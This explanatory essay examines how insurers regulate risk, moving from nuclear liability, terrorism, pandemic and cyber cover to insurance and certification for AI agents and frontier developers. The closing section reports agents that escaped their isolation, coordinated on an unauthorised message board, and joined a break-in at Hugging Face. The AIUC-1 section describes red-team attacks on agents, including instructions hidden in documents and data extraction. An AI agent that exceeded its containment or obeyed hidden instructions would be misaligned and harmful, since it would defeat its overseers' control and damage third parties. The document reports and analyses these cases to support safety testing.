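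Nuclear operators solved the free-riding problems among themselves better than most industries. They share the cost of learning from mishaps and of inspecting the plants that could ruin everyone's reputation, and a company cannot easily refuse its share while it needs NEIL's insurance. ANI and NEIL have no direct competitors for the cover that the NRC requires, so both can expect to benefit if their inspections prevent claims. It also helped that there were only a few dozen companies, which were easy to find and could not move their reactors.

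New, smaller reactors could upset this arrangement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), owners of reactors of 100 megawatts or more all owe the same retrospective premiums for each reactor. Owners of smaller reactors owe nothing, and the old limit of $560 million, most of it federal money, still applies to them. Most of these smaller reactors are now used for research. But if companies build many small commercial reactors, their owners will benefit from the industry's reputation, and could badly damage it, without owing anything after an accident at a large plant. INPO could still recruit these owners if their insurers or the regulator insisted.

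The NRC recommended extending the Act for only ten years, mainly because of uncertainty about new designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress later extended it for forty years. The closure of older plants is also a problem, because each large reactor that leaves the pool reduces the possible compensation by $158 million.

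### The cap on liability

However much operators cooperate, the American liability fund can pay for no more than $16.3 billion of damage. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at Fukushima at more than $200 billion, while the private money available under Japanese law is about $1.1 billion. Some of the $200 billion may be for cleaning up the plant itself, which the American fund would not cover, but even $100 billion of claims would be about six times the fund's limit.

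The cap on liability is a subsidy, because without it operators would have to insure against claims above the cap or risk losing their companies. The economist Heyes argues that investors who face the full consequences of their choices can generally be trusted to choose sound projects, but that the Act has largely freed individual operators from liability for damage outside their plants. Reason went further and proposed abolishing both the Act and the NRC and letting an organisation that answers to insurers set and enforce the standards.

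A problem with Reason's plan is that insurers have never offered much more than half a billion dollars of coverage in today's money, and they pay nothing for damage above a policy's limit.

Defenders' better argument for the Act is the size of its fund. In 2019 the American scheme could draw on more private money than the next ten countries' schemes combined. Without it, if a company with one reactor and $2 billion of assets had an accident, the victims could hope for little more than its insurance and whatever was left after bankruptcy. Defenders also argue that the Act has cost taxpayers almost nothing, as Arceneaux and colleagues point out, but this proves little, because an insurer that gives its cover away also loses nothing until there is a claim.

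Japan shows that removing the cap is not enough. Its law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but Tokyo Electric, which ran Fukushima, could not pay the claims, and the government had to support it and take control. Unlimited liability had not made the company careful enough either. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, but the company did not build defences to withstand one.

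The NRC considers an accident like Fukushima unlikely in the United States, and it has required plants to make improvements since that accident. It accepts that a very rare accident could still exceed the fund. If claims used up more than 15 percent of the money, a federal court would have to approve a plan for deciding whom to pay first. Congress has promised to consider further help if the money runs out, but it has not said how much it would provide, so any further compensation would depend on the politics at the time.

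Operators pay nothing for this last layer of protection. Trout suggests that the government could charge for the risks that private insurers will not take through a well-designed public backstop, a promise to pay part of the losses above a set level. If each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an accident that left $184 billion unpaid, the fair charge would be $1.84 million a year, more than the average plant pays ANI. At 1 in a million, it would be $184,000. No one knows the right figure, but a charge that rose with a plant's own risk would give its owner some reason to prevent the accidents that other operators and their insurers will not pay for.

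## Terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks: cover withdrawn or limited

Nuclear insurers knew from the start that they were covering a possible catastrophe, so they limited what they would pay. American insurers, by contrast, gave little thought to terrorism before September 2001. Ordinary commercial policies covered it at no extra charge, and Trout notes that insurers had reacted little to attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

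The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion in damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of that, more than for any earlier event. Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of the insured losses, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies.

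Customers who could still buy cover paid far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks it paid $6.9 million for $150 million, so each dollar of cover cost more than 275 times as much. The price rose even though O'Hare had not been attacked, because the old premium had allowed almost nothing for terrorism and insurers now had less capital to put at risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the loss of cover halted construction and grounded aviation.

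### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act shares losses

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability policy, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. In return, the government pays part of the largest losses. The Act lets insurers choose the price, and customers may decline the cover.

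An attack counts only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as terrorism. It must cause at least $5 million of insured losses, and the attackers must have been trying to coerce the American public or influence the US government. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year, a threshold known as the trigger. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the previous year on the kinds of policy the Act covers. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent.

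The table shows what this means for an insurer that earned $5 billion of these premiums and so has a $1 billion deductible.

| Insurer's terrorism losses | Insurer pays | Government pays | Insurer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 | 100% |
| $3 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 47% |
| $11 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | 27% |

Insurers and the government together owe at most $100 billion for attacks in any one year. Policyholders bear any losses above that unless Congress approves more money.

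The government may later recover what it paid through surcharges on commercial insurance, a process called recoupment. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* explains that recoupment is mandatory after smaller attacks but optional for the largest losses. The threshold is the amount that the insurance industry as a whole has to bear. Suppose that amount is $40 billion. If an attack costs $30 billion and the government pays $12 billion of it, the Treasury must recover the $12 billion. If insurers have paid more than $40 billion themselves, it need not recover anything. Taxpayers may therefore bear part of the cost of a very large attack, while commercial policyholders eventually repay the government after a smaller one.

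Congress has moved more of the cost to insurers over time. A 2015 law gradually raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million, cut the government's share from 85 to 80 percent and raised the industry's retention from $27.5 billion to $37.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The retention has since followed the sum of insurers' deductibles.

### Little reward for prevention

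The Act gives insurers less reason to encourage security than if they paid the whole loss. Suppose the insurer in the table covers a $3 billion tower that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of being destroyed by a bomb. Barriers that halve the chance would prevent an expected $150,000 of damage a year. The insurer would save $70,000 of that and the government $80,000. If the barriers cost $100,000 a year, they are worth having, but the insurer cannot offer a discount large enough to pay for them.

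The government could pass on its $80,000 by charging for its share of the risk and giving a discount for barriers. But insurers pay no premium for the federal cover (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Recoupment does not provide this discount either, because owners across the country pay the surcharge whether or not they have installed barriers.

The price of terrorism cover is also too low for a discount to matter much. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned $64.1 billion for it between 2003 and 2025, or between 1 and 2 percent of the premiums on these kinds of policy. An owner who pays $1 million a year for commercial insurance therefore pays perhaps $10,000 to $20,000 for terrorism cover. Even a 50 percent discount would save at most about $10,000 a year, which would not buy much security. The premiums for those 23 years were only slightly more than the $59 billion,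 in 2024 money, that the 2001 attacks cost insurers, though adjusting the premiums for inflation would widen the gap.

Terrorism is also harder to prevent one building at a time than fire is, because a barrier may send the bomber to the house next door, while a sprinkler helps protect that house too. In *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026), Jimi Grande, who represents mutual insurers in Washington, similarly says that terrorists look for vulnerable places and adapt to defences. He adds that governments keep data on attempted attacks secret. Terrorism insurers therefore mostly cannot learn from bombs that police found in time, the way boiler insurers learned from cracks that had not yet caused an explosion.

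Insurers make some use of what they know about terrorism risk. Trout reports that firms now sell models of it and that insurance prices differ at least between industries. Underwriters have told researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing. This evidence does not show that insured buildings became harder to attack.

The Act has been more successful at keeping cover available, which was its purpose. Congress let it lapse for 12 days around the start of 2015, and the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* describes how exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. These filings show that insurers had prepared to stop offering terrorism cover, but the senator was arguing for renewal, and 12 days is too short to show whether private cover would have returned at a higher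 price.

The Act expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension to the same year by unanimous consent on 28 September. The chambers still had to agree on a single text because their bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The programme has never made a payment, because no Treasury Secretary has certified an attack. As with nuclear power, it proves little that the programme has cost taxpayers almost nothing, though supporters often mention it.

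### Pandemics: the same disease in two kinds of policy

Life insurers had planned for a pandemic long before Covid-19. They used records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many extra death claims they might have to pay, and European solvency rules required them to hold capital against that risk. Trout finds that they came through Covid-19 fairly well. They were probably also lucky that the disease mostly killed people past working age, who tend to hold less life cover.

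Business-interruption insurers were much less prepared. Their policies replace a firm's income while it cannot operate, usually after a fire or other physical damage. Few had foreseen that governments would close thousands of undamaged businesses for months. Some that believed they had excluded pandemics lost in court because their wording was unclear. In January 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled for policyholders on most of the wordings in a test case. Most American courts sided with insurers, reasoning that the virus had not physically damaged the premises.

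A lockdown is much harder to insure than a rise in deaths. Suppose a life insurer covers 100,000 people of working age and expects 300 of them to die this year. A pandemic that raises deaths by 20 percent adds 60 claims. Now suppose another insurer covers 10,000 restaurants, and fires normally close 50 of them a year at a cost of $50,000 each. That insurer expects to pay $2.5 million. A lockdown that closes every restaurant for as long as a fire would costs it $500 million, 200 times as much.

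Better pandemic forecasting would have saved business-interruption insurers money, but it would not have prevented lockdowns. Insurers could have charged more, held more capital or written clearer exclusions. To reduce harm, though, insurers need clients who can take precautions, and a restaurant owner can't take any against a national closure.

### Why insurers did not become a UL for software

Companies can do a lot to protect themselves from cyber attacks, such as installing security updates, keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach, and requiring staff to prove their identity with more than a password. Cyber insurance covers costs such as restoring data, lost income, lawyers and sometimes ransoms, so insurers have reason to want companies to take these precautions. Many people hoped insurers would improve computer security the way fire insurers had made wiring safer.

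Underwriters Laboratories (UL) dealt with the makers of the products it tested, whereas cyber insurers mostly cover companies that use software. A hospital, for example, cannot redesign its operating system to earn a discount on its premium. Software licences usually disclaim most liability, so software makers have less need of an insurer's approval. Attackers also change their methods, while electricity always behaves the same way. Software makers change their products constantly too. UL made manufacturers consult it before altering a listed socket, but a similar rule for software could delay an urgent security fix.

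Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurers had done little to make their clients more secure, and one of their main criticisms was of how insurers price individual firms. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues had earlier studied the pricing rules that American cyber insurers filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and many others started from a client's revenue or assets, then adjusted for its industry and security. An insurer can roughly estimate from revenue how much a firm could lose, but can learn little from it about whether the firm keeps good backups.

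Insurers also relied on checklists. A client that answers "yes" to a question about backups may never have tried to restore one. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company. The company had said it required a second proof of identity from administrators. Travelers checked this answer only after a ransomware attack had led to a claim, too late to help prevent the attack, and found that the company used the protection only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

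Insurers would have lost customers by inspecting more thoroughly. An insurer that spends a week examining a client's network has to charge for the work, while a competitor that uses a two-page form can offer a quicker, cheaper quotation. Even if the client chooses the inspection, the competitor can win its business later, once the network is safer.

Insurers might still have learned which precautions work by studying past attacks, but lawyers often prevented this. After a breach, the client's lawyers usually hire the technical investigators, because American law may then let the client withhold the findings from people who sue. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report, which gave lawyers more reason to be careful. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of lawyers, insurers and investigators, and found that lawyers often told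 investigators to leave out recommendations or write no report, and limited what insurers could see.

This secrecy also hurts the client, whose own engineers may never get a written list of what to repair. A cyber insurer can collect thousands of claims and still know little about what caused the incidents behind them. By contrast, Hartford Steam Boiler published its findings on explosions. Several large cyber insurers have pooled claims data since 2021 through the company CyberAcuView, but pooling helps less when the investigators have written nothing down.

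### NotPetya and the Merck dispute

In June 2017, attackers hid a malicious program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program, now known as NotPetya, spread by itself between computers and scrambled their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. It spread from companies' offices in Ukraine to their networks around the world. The American drug maker Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion.

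Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage, including the destruction of data, from any cause it did not exclude. The insurers had not priced these policies for a worldwide cyber attack. The industry calls such cover "silent" because the policy neither expressly covers cyber attacks nor clearly excludes them. Many of Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. In February 2018, eight months after the attack, the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for it.

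A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied to military action, not to an attack on the software of a company outside any conflict. They also had reason to read it narrowly, since courts generally interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. The dispute over what the policies covered ended in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, when Merck settled with the remaining insurers shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

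Insurers responded by making their exclusions clearer. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and internet connections. These exclusions make sense for an insurer because such events could cause claims from nearly all its clients at once, but they also leave the insurer with no financial reason to help clients prepare for these events.

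Clearer wording does not settle disputes over who carried out an attack. A company may need money within days to rebuild its network, but a government may take months to name the attacker, or decide not to.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act can apply to cyber attacks, but it would probably not have helped with NotPetya, because the Act requires an attempt to coerce Americans or their government and the attackers seem to have been aiming at Ukraine. The Act also reimburses insurers only for claims they owe under their policies, so a loss that a policy excludes is paid by neither the insurer nor the government. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that the Act was not designed for cyber risk and proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme. Such a programme could keep cover available after a very large attack, but it would give insurers less reason to care about their clients' security unless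 the government charged less to insurers whose clients were better protected.

### What a low loss ratio can show

Trout argues, against the sceptics, that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, American cyber insurers paid out 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims, a lower share than in previous years, even though NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Prices stayed steady for the next two years. Between 2015 and 2017, only a few of the specialist insurers that sell the largest and most complicated cyber policies had losses above their premiums, and they usually recovered within a year or two.

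These figures are good evidence that cyber attacks were not ruining cyber insurers, but weaker evidence that insurers had priced NotPetya correctly, because much of the loss fell on other policies. Merck's claim, which was on property insurance, was nearly half of the $3 billion. If all $3 billion had been claimed on American cyber policies in 2017, a ratio of 32.4 percent would have required more than $9 billion of premiums, several times what the market collected that year. Trout also treats ratios below 40 percent as a sign that insurers may be charging too much.

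Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits contributed to the profits, and that totals show little about how individual clients are priced. An insurer can be profitable without making its clients safer. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies against an attack that would cost each of them $1 million. Half are careful and have a 0.5 percent chance of an attack this year, and half are careless and have a 1.5 percent chance. The insurer expects ten attacks, costing $10 million. If it charges every company $25,000, its loss ratio is 40 percent, within the normal range. But a careless company that becomes careful still pays $25,000, even though its expected losses fall by $10,000 a year.

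Exclusions can lower the ratio further without reducing the damage from attacks. According to Trout, one 2023 estimate was that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe would cause $30 billion in insured losses in the United States. In a different scenario from the same year, total US economic losses reached $1.1 trillion over five years. The estimates describe different events and cannot be compared directly, but they suggest that insurers would pay for only a small part of the losses from a very large attack.

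Cyber insurance claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, mainly because of ransomware, and insurers raised their prices. Trout attributes the surge to Covid-19, because criminals exploited the confusion as staff moved hurriedly to working from home. He thinks insurers failed to foresee the pandemic rather than failed to price cyber risk, and notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to earlier levels. The pandemic probably did make attacks easier, but ransomware gangs were growing before it began. Insurers also became much stricter about security during the surge, so part of the later improvement may have come from better-protected clients. That would support regulation by insurance more strongly than Trout's own explanation does.

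### Do insurers' conditions prevent attacks?

The best-known new condition was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. By 2022 many insurers would not cover a company without it.

Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2023 that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of an intruder taking over a given business account by about 99 percent, and by nearly as much where the password had already leaked. But an insurer pays for attacks on a whole company, and an intruder may need only one old account without this protection, or may get in through faulty software without logging in.

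A 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication broadly were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. If 10 in 100 companies without it were attacked successfully, about 7 in 100 with it would be. The benefit depended on using it for all remote access, administrators' accounts and sensitive data, and a single yes-or-no question would not reveal whether a company did so.

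This is evidence that multi-factor authentication helps, but not that the insurers' requirement caused the difference. Companies that adopt it thoroughly probably take more care in other ways, and some would have adopted it without the requirement. The answers were also self-reported.

Insurers could test the effect of requiring multi-factor authentication much as Boomhower tested the effect of requiring bonds for Texas oil wells. Cyber policies usually run for a year, so when an insurer introduced the requirement, some clients had to comply months before others because their policies renewed earlier. If claims fell first among those clients, the requirement was probably working. An insurer could do this with its own records, though its competitors could free ride on any results it published.

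## Certificates and insurance for AI agents

AI agents are systems that take a general instruction in ordinary language, plan how to carry it out, and act with little or no human supervision, for example by refunding a customer or changing a company's software. Most business insurance policies do not mention them, so insurers may already be covering agents' mistakes without having charged for the risk, as Merck's property insurers were with cyber attacks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them, that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent cover of this kind. It also reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a push to sell new products.

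The best-known claims involve AI that gave false information. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking at least $110 million from Google, whose AI search summaries allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It finds that misinformation is the most common problem in the incidents, while the lawsuits mostly concern intellectual property. An insurer that looked only at court cases would therefore misjudge what tends to go wrong.

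### Insurers start to exclude AI

AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, three large American insurers, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability policies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even when a product merely includes AI. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted them available in case claims increased.

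Other insurers can use ready-made wording from the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard policy language for much of American commercial insurance. Most of the old fire-rating bureaus merged into the office, which is now part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 it has offered exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms for general liability policies. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

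These forms are optional. The law firm Jones Day argues in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that ordinary policies still cover many AI losses. For example, employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool.

An exclusion gives the insurer no reason to care whether a client's chatbot is safe, and it treats careful and careless clients alike. Exclusions could still help safety indirectly, because a company that loses its cover may look for a separate AI policy, and the seller can require tests. But this depends on the company noticing the exclusion, and AI Central warns that many will miss it because it arrives as an attachment to a renewed policy.

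### One model, thousands of claims

Insurers most fear a fault in a model that many of their clients use. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. According to Tom's Hardware's account of his comments, they could not absorb a failure at a model's supplier that causes a thousand losses at once.

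An insurer covering 1,000 companies that all use one model would owe $5 billion at once if that model's failure cost each of them $5 million. This is a serious concern because AI use is concentrated. Trout and colleagues, in a report led by AIUC, cite a figure of over 80 percent for the share of deployments that depend on three model providers.

Technology failures have already caused losses on this scale. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business's *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The outage shows how dependence on a shared supplier can spread losses, though it gives little indication of how often AI models will fail.

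Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, since nobody can yet insure them. The business using the model would then bear the loss and could recover little of it from the AI vendor, because standard contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. A company that pays $50,000 a year for a chatbot and loses $2 million because of it could recover only $50,000. The company therefore has good reason to ask for proof that the chatbot is safe, but the vendor has little reason to provide it unless customers insist.

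### Four proposals from Washington

State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI from coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting by The Information that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests to do so. An approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so the figure does not show how many policies contain one.

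Allen makes four proposals:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would run a database of AI incidents.
- Federal and state officials would examine exclusion forms together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to which the state regulators belong.
- The government would introduce a public backstop in stages, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power.
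- The state would license private bodies to check AI developers. Allen calls these independent verification organizations.

The database would be the least risky place to start. Every insurer would benefit from shared records of AI failures, even one that contributed nothing, so public funding would avoid a free-riding problem. Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary database at NIST, where companies could report anonymously, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Insurers will learn little from a database if lawyers keep the causes of incidents out of it, as cyber insurance shows.

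Reviewing exclusion forms could keep cover available, but an insurer that cannot exclude a risk it fears may charge every client more or stop selling the policy. A backstop would make the insurer more willing to keep selling it. Allen's main concern is that a lack of insurance will slow the adoption of AI, and a backstop could solve that problem without making AI any safer. If the government provided the backstop free of charge, as it does for terrorism, insurers would have less reason to ask clients for precautions.

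### New policies for AI mistakes

Other insurers see a market in the risks their competitors are leaving. Hartford Steam Boiler, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. In one of the company's examples, reported by AI Central, a chatbot writes an installation guide for an appliance and a customer who follows it suffers water damage. QBE covers some fines under the European Union's AI Act if the client can show that it followed the Act's governance rules.

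Several of the newer sellers are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers provide the money to pay claims. One of them, Armilla, offers up to $25 million of cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. According to FF News, its policies cover harms including false output, a decline in a model's performance, leaked data and failures by AI agents. Testudo, another managing general agent in the Lloyd's market, offers up to $9.25 million for claims over what generative AI produces, according to Atrium, one of its backers.

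These limits are small for the companies that build the largest models. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated books, according to S&P Global. That is 60 times Armilla's maximum.

### How an agent earns the AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC has gone furthest in combining insurance with certification. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that it has since raised $40 million. Its founders include Rune Kvist, who previously worked at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani. Cristian Trout, who has defended regulation by insurance and led the report on agents, also works there.

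The company wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, after talking to more than 500 people at businesses that use AI. It has over 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist said that much of the standard concerns disclosure. An agent's maker has to disclose how the agent behaves, and a hospital and a shop can then decide differently whether that behavior is good enough.

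To certify an agent, AIUC first compares the developer's safeguards with the standard. After the developer has filled the gaps, AIUC attacks the agent using thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. The testers might try to make it invent a refund policy, reveal private data or obey instructions hidden in a document. An outside auditor then collects evidence that the developer has the required policies and safeguards. Schellman (2026), an accounting and compliance firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts a year, and repeats its technical tests every quarter. Kvist said the developer usually pays a five- or six-figure fee.

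Kvist said that certain attacks sometimes succeed against agents up to 25 percent of the time in the first round, and that fixes often cut this rate by 90 percent. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because many developers have given these attacks little thought. The lower rate may still not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 94 percent chance of succeeding within ten tries. At 2.5 percent, 100 tries give a 92 percent chance, and software can make 100 tries quickly. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, raised a study in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they tested. Kvist replied that there was no neat point at which to stop testing, and that the amount of testing depends on how much assurance customers will pay for.

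Insurers can use the test results in place of the claims records they lack. Dattani reasons that the tests show how often and how badly an agent fails, and insurers already know what a data leak or a lawsuit costs. However, the premium also depends on how often people attack the agent in real use, which testing alone cannot establish. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year and fails 2.5 percent of attacks. The insurer should expect two or three failures a year if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, but 250 if one in 100 is.

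The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an agent, so the developer decides which product to submit. He advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, because a vague description may not match what they are buying. He also advises asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An AI developer might change its agent several times between quarterly tests, whereas makers of goods listed by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had to consult UL before changing them.

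### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and voice agents for businesses, became the first company with insurance based on AIUC-1. Its customers had deployed more than three million of these agents for tasks such as answering support calls. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) states that the product went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that the results persuaded "leading insurers" to offer cover. It gives the example of one risk, that an agent tells a customer something false, and TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) also mentions leaked data.

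AIUC's announcement does not name the insurers, the coverage limit or the excluded losses, and neither company appears to have published any claims figures. A customer therefore cannot tell from public information whether the policy would cover a serious loss. If the limit were $10 million and the same false answer cost 10,000 customers $5,000 each, the policy would pay only a fifth of the damage.

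Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC promised at its launch to tie the price and availability of insurance directly to audit results. Outsiders cannot check whether it has done so without seeing the prices. A low rate of claims against certified agents would not prove that certification reduces losses, because careful developers are probably more likely to apply for certification, just as careful mill owners were more likely to join a mutual insurer.

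### Who pays if the certificate is wrong?

AIUC's founders compare their plan to UL, but the two divide the work differently. The table also includes FM, the successor to the New England mill owners' mutuals.

| Job | UL in its early years | FM | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | UL | FM | AIUC |
| Tests the product | UL | FM | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | UL | FM | AIUC |
| Pays for the tests | Manufacturers and fire insurers | Manufacturers | AI developers |
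| Sells the insurance | Fire insurers | FM | AIUC |
| Pays the claims | Fire insurers | FM | Partner insurers |

Unlike UL, AIUC started with investors' money and had to persuade insurers to rely on its tests. Developers choose their auditors from those AIUC authorises, which gives the auditors a reason to make the process easy. AIUC also helps developers, especially small firms, fix the problems it finds, so its testers, like UL's engineers, may be reluctant to fail a product they have helped to improve.

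Zeltser relays an argument by the security researcher Zack Korman that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, another issuer-pays business. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* quotes the consultant Mike Kim, who warns buyers that "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity".

That would be less worrying if AIUC paid the claims itself, as FM and Hartford Steam Boiler do, but its partners pay them instead.

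The founders reply that AIUC still has money at stake. Dattani said in the podcast that AIUC would become a managing general agent whose income depends on the insurers' profit, so it would earn little or nothing after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC if its judgement proved poor, which would put it out of business. He thought Moody's, by contrast, risked only its reputation.

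The strength of this incentive depends on AIUC's share of the profit, which does not appear to be public. Suppose AIUC receives 20 percent of the insurers' profit on all its policies, and a weak agent has a 10 percent chance a year of causing a $5 million claim. The developer pays $200,000 for the insurance and pays AIUC $100,000 for the certificate. Expected claims are $500,000, so the policy loses $300,000 on average. If the other policies earn enough to absorb the loss, AIUC bears $60,000 of it through a smaller profit share. AIUC then gains $40,000 by certifying the agent, before the cost of testing, while the insurers lose $240,000. With a 50 percent share, AIUC would lose $50,000 and do better to refuse.

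According to Mindgard, AIUC earns both an ordinary commission and a contingent commission, which normally depends on claims. The ordinary commission depends on sales, so it would tempt AIUC more to certify a weak agent. Unless AIUC has put its own capital behind the policies, it can lose only its income and future business, however large the accident. The insurers are probably the better safeguard, since they can study the test results and withdraw if too many certified agents cause claims. Insurers' representatives sat on the councils that reviewed UL's findings, but it is unclear whether AIUC's partners have a similar say over its certificates.

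### Harms outside the market

The new policies mostly cover ordinary business losses, such as those from a false answer, a data leak or a defamatory advertisement. Businesses that buy agents care about these harms because they may have to pay for them. They care less about harm to strangers whom criminals might attack with an agent's help. Kvist said that tests for such wider harms were the most disputed part of the standard because they could seem excessive to any one buyer. AIUC included some anyway, reasoning that a single disaster could set back the whole industry. Buyers still have little reason to pay for thorough testing of these harms, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society.

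Kvist hopes insurers will start with losses of millions or tens of millions of dollars, learn from many small incidents, and eventually cover losses in the tens of billions. The report on agents, which he co-wrote, casts doubt on part of this plan. It argues that the usual approach of starting with limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate will not work for AI, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. It proposes relying more on tests of current agents, and suggests that companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

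Testers can fairly easily detect an agent's tendency to invent refund policies, because they can count the mistakes. Tests are less informative about failures that require an unusual combination of events, or that only a more capable future agent could cause. Even in their optimistic forecast, Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurance to cover weapons of mass destruction made with AI, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over AI. They suggest special arrangements for these risks, including a public backstop and a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers.

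## Proposals to insure and verify frontier AI developers

Insurers have so far sold AI coverage mainly to businesses that build or use agents, but the largest losses could come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Some proposals would have these developers pay private verifiers, licensed by the state, to assess their safety. Others would require them to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging their safety also pays when its judgement is wrong.

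### What developers gain from one another's caution

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

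A developer that worked out how to contain such agents would have trouble keeping the benefit to itself. Safety research is expensive up front and its results spread easily, which Trout gives as one reason developers do too little of it. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, so its rivals could study what went wrong without paying for the investigation.

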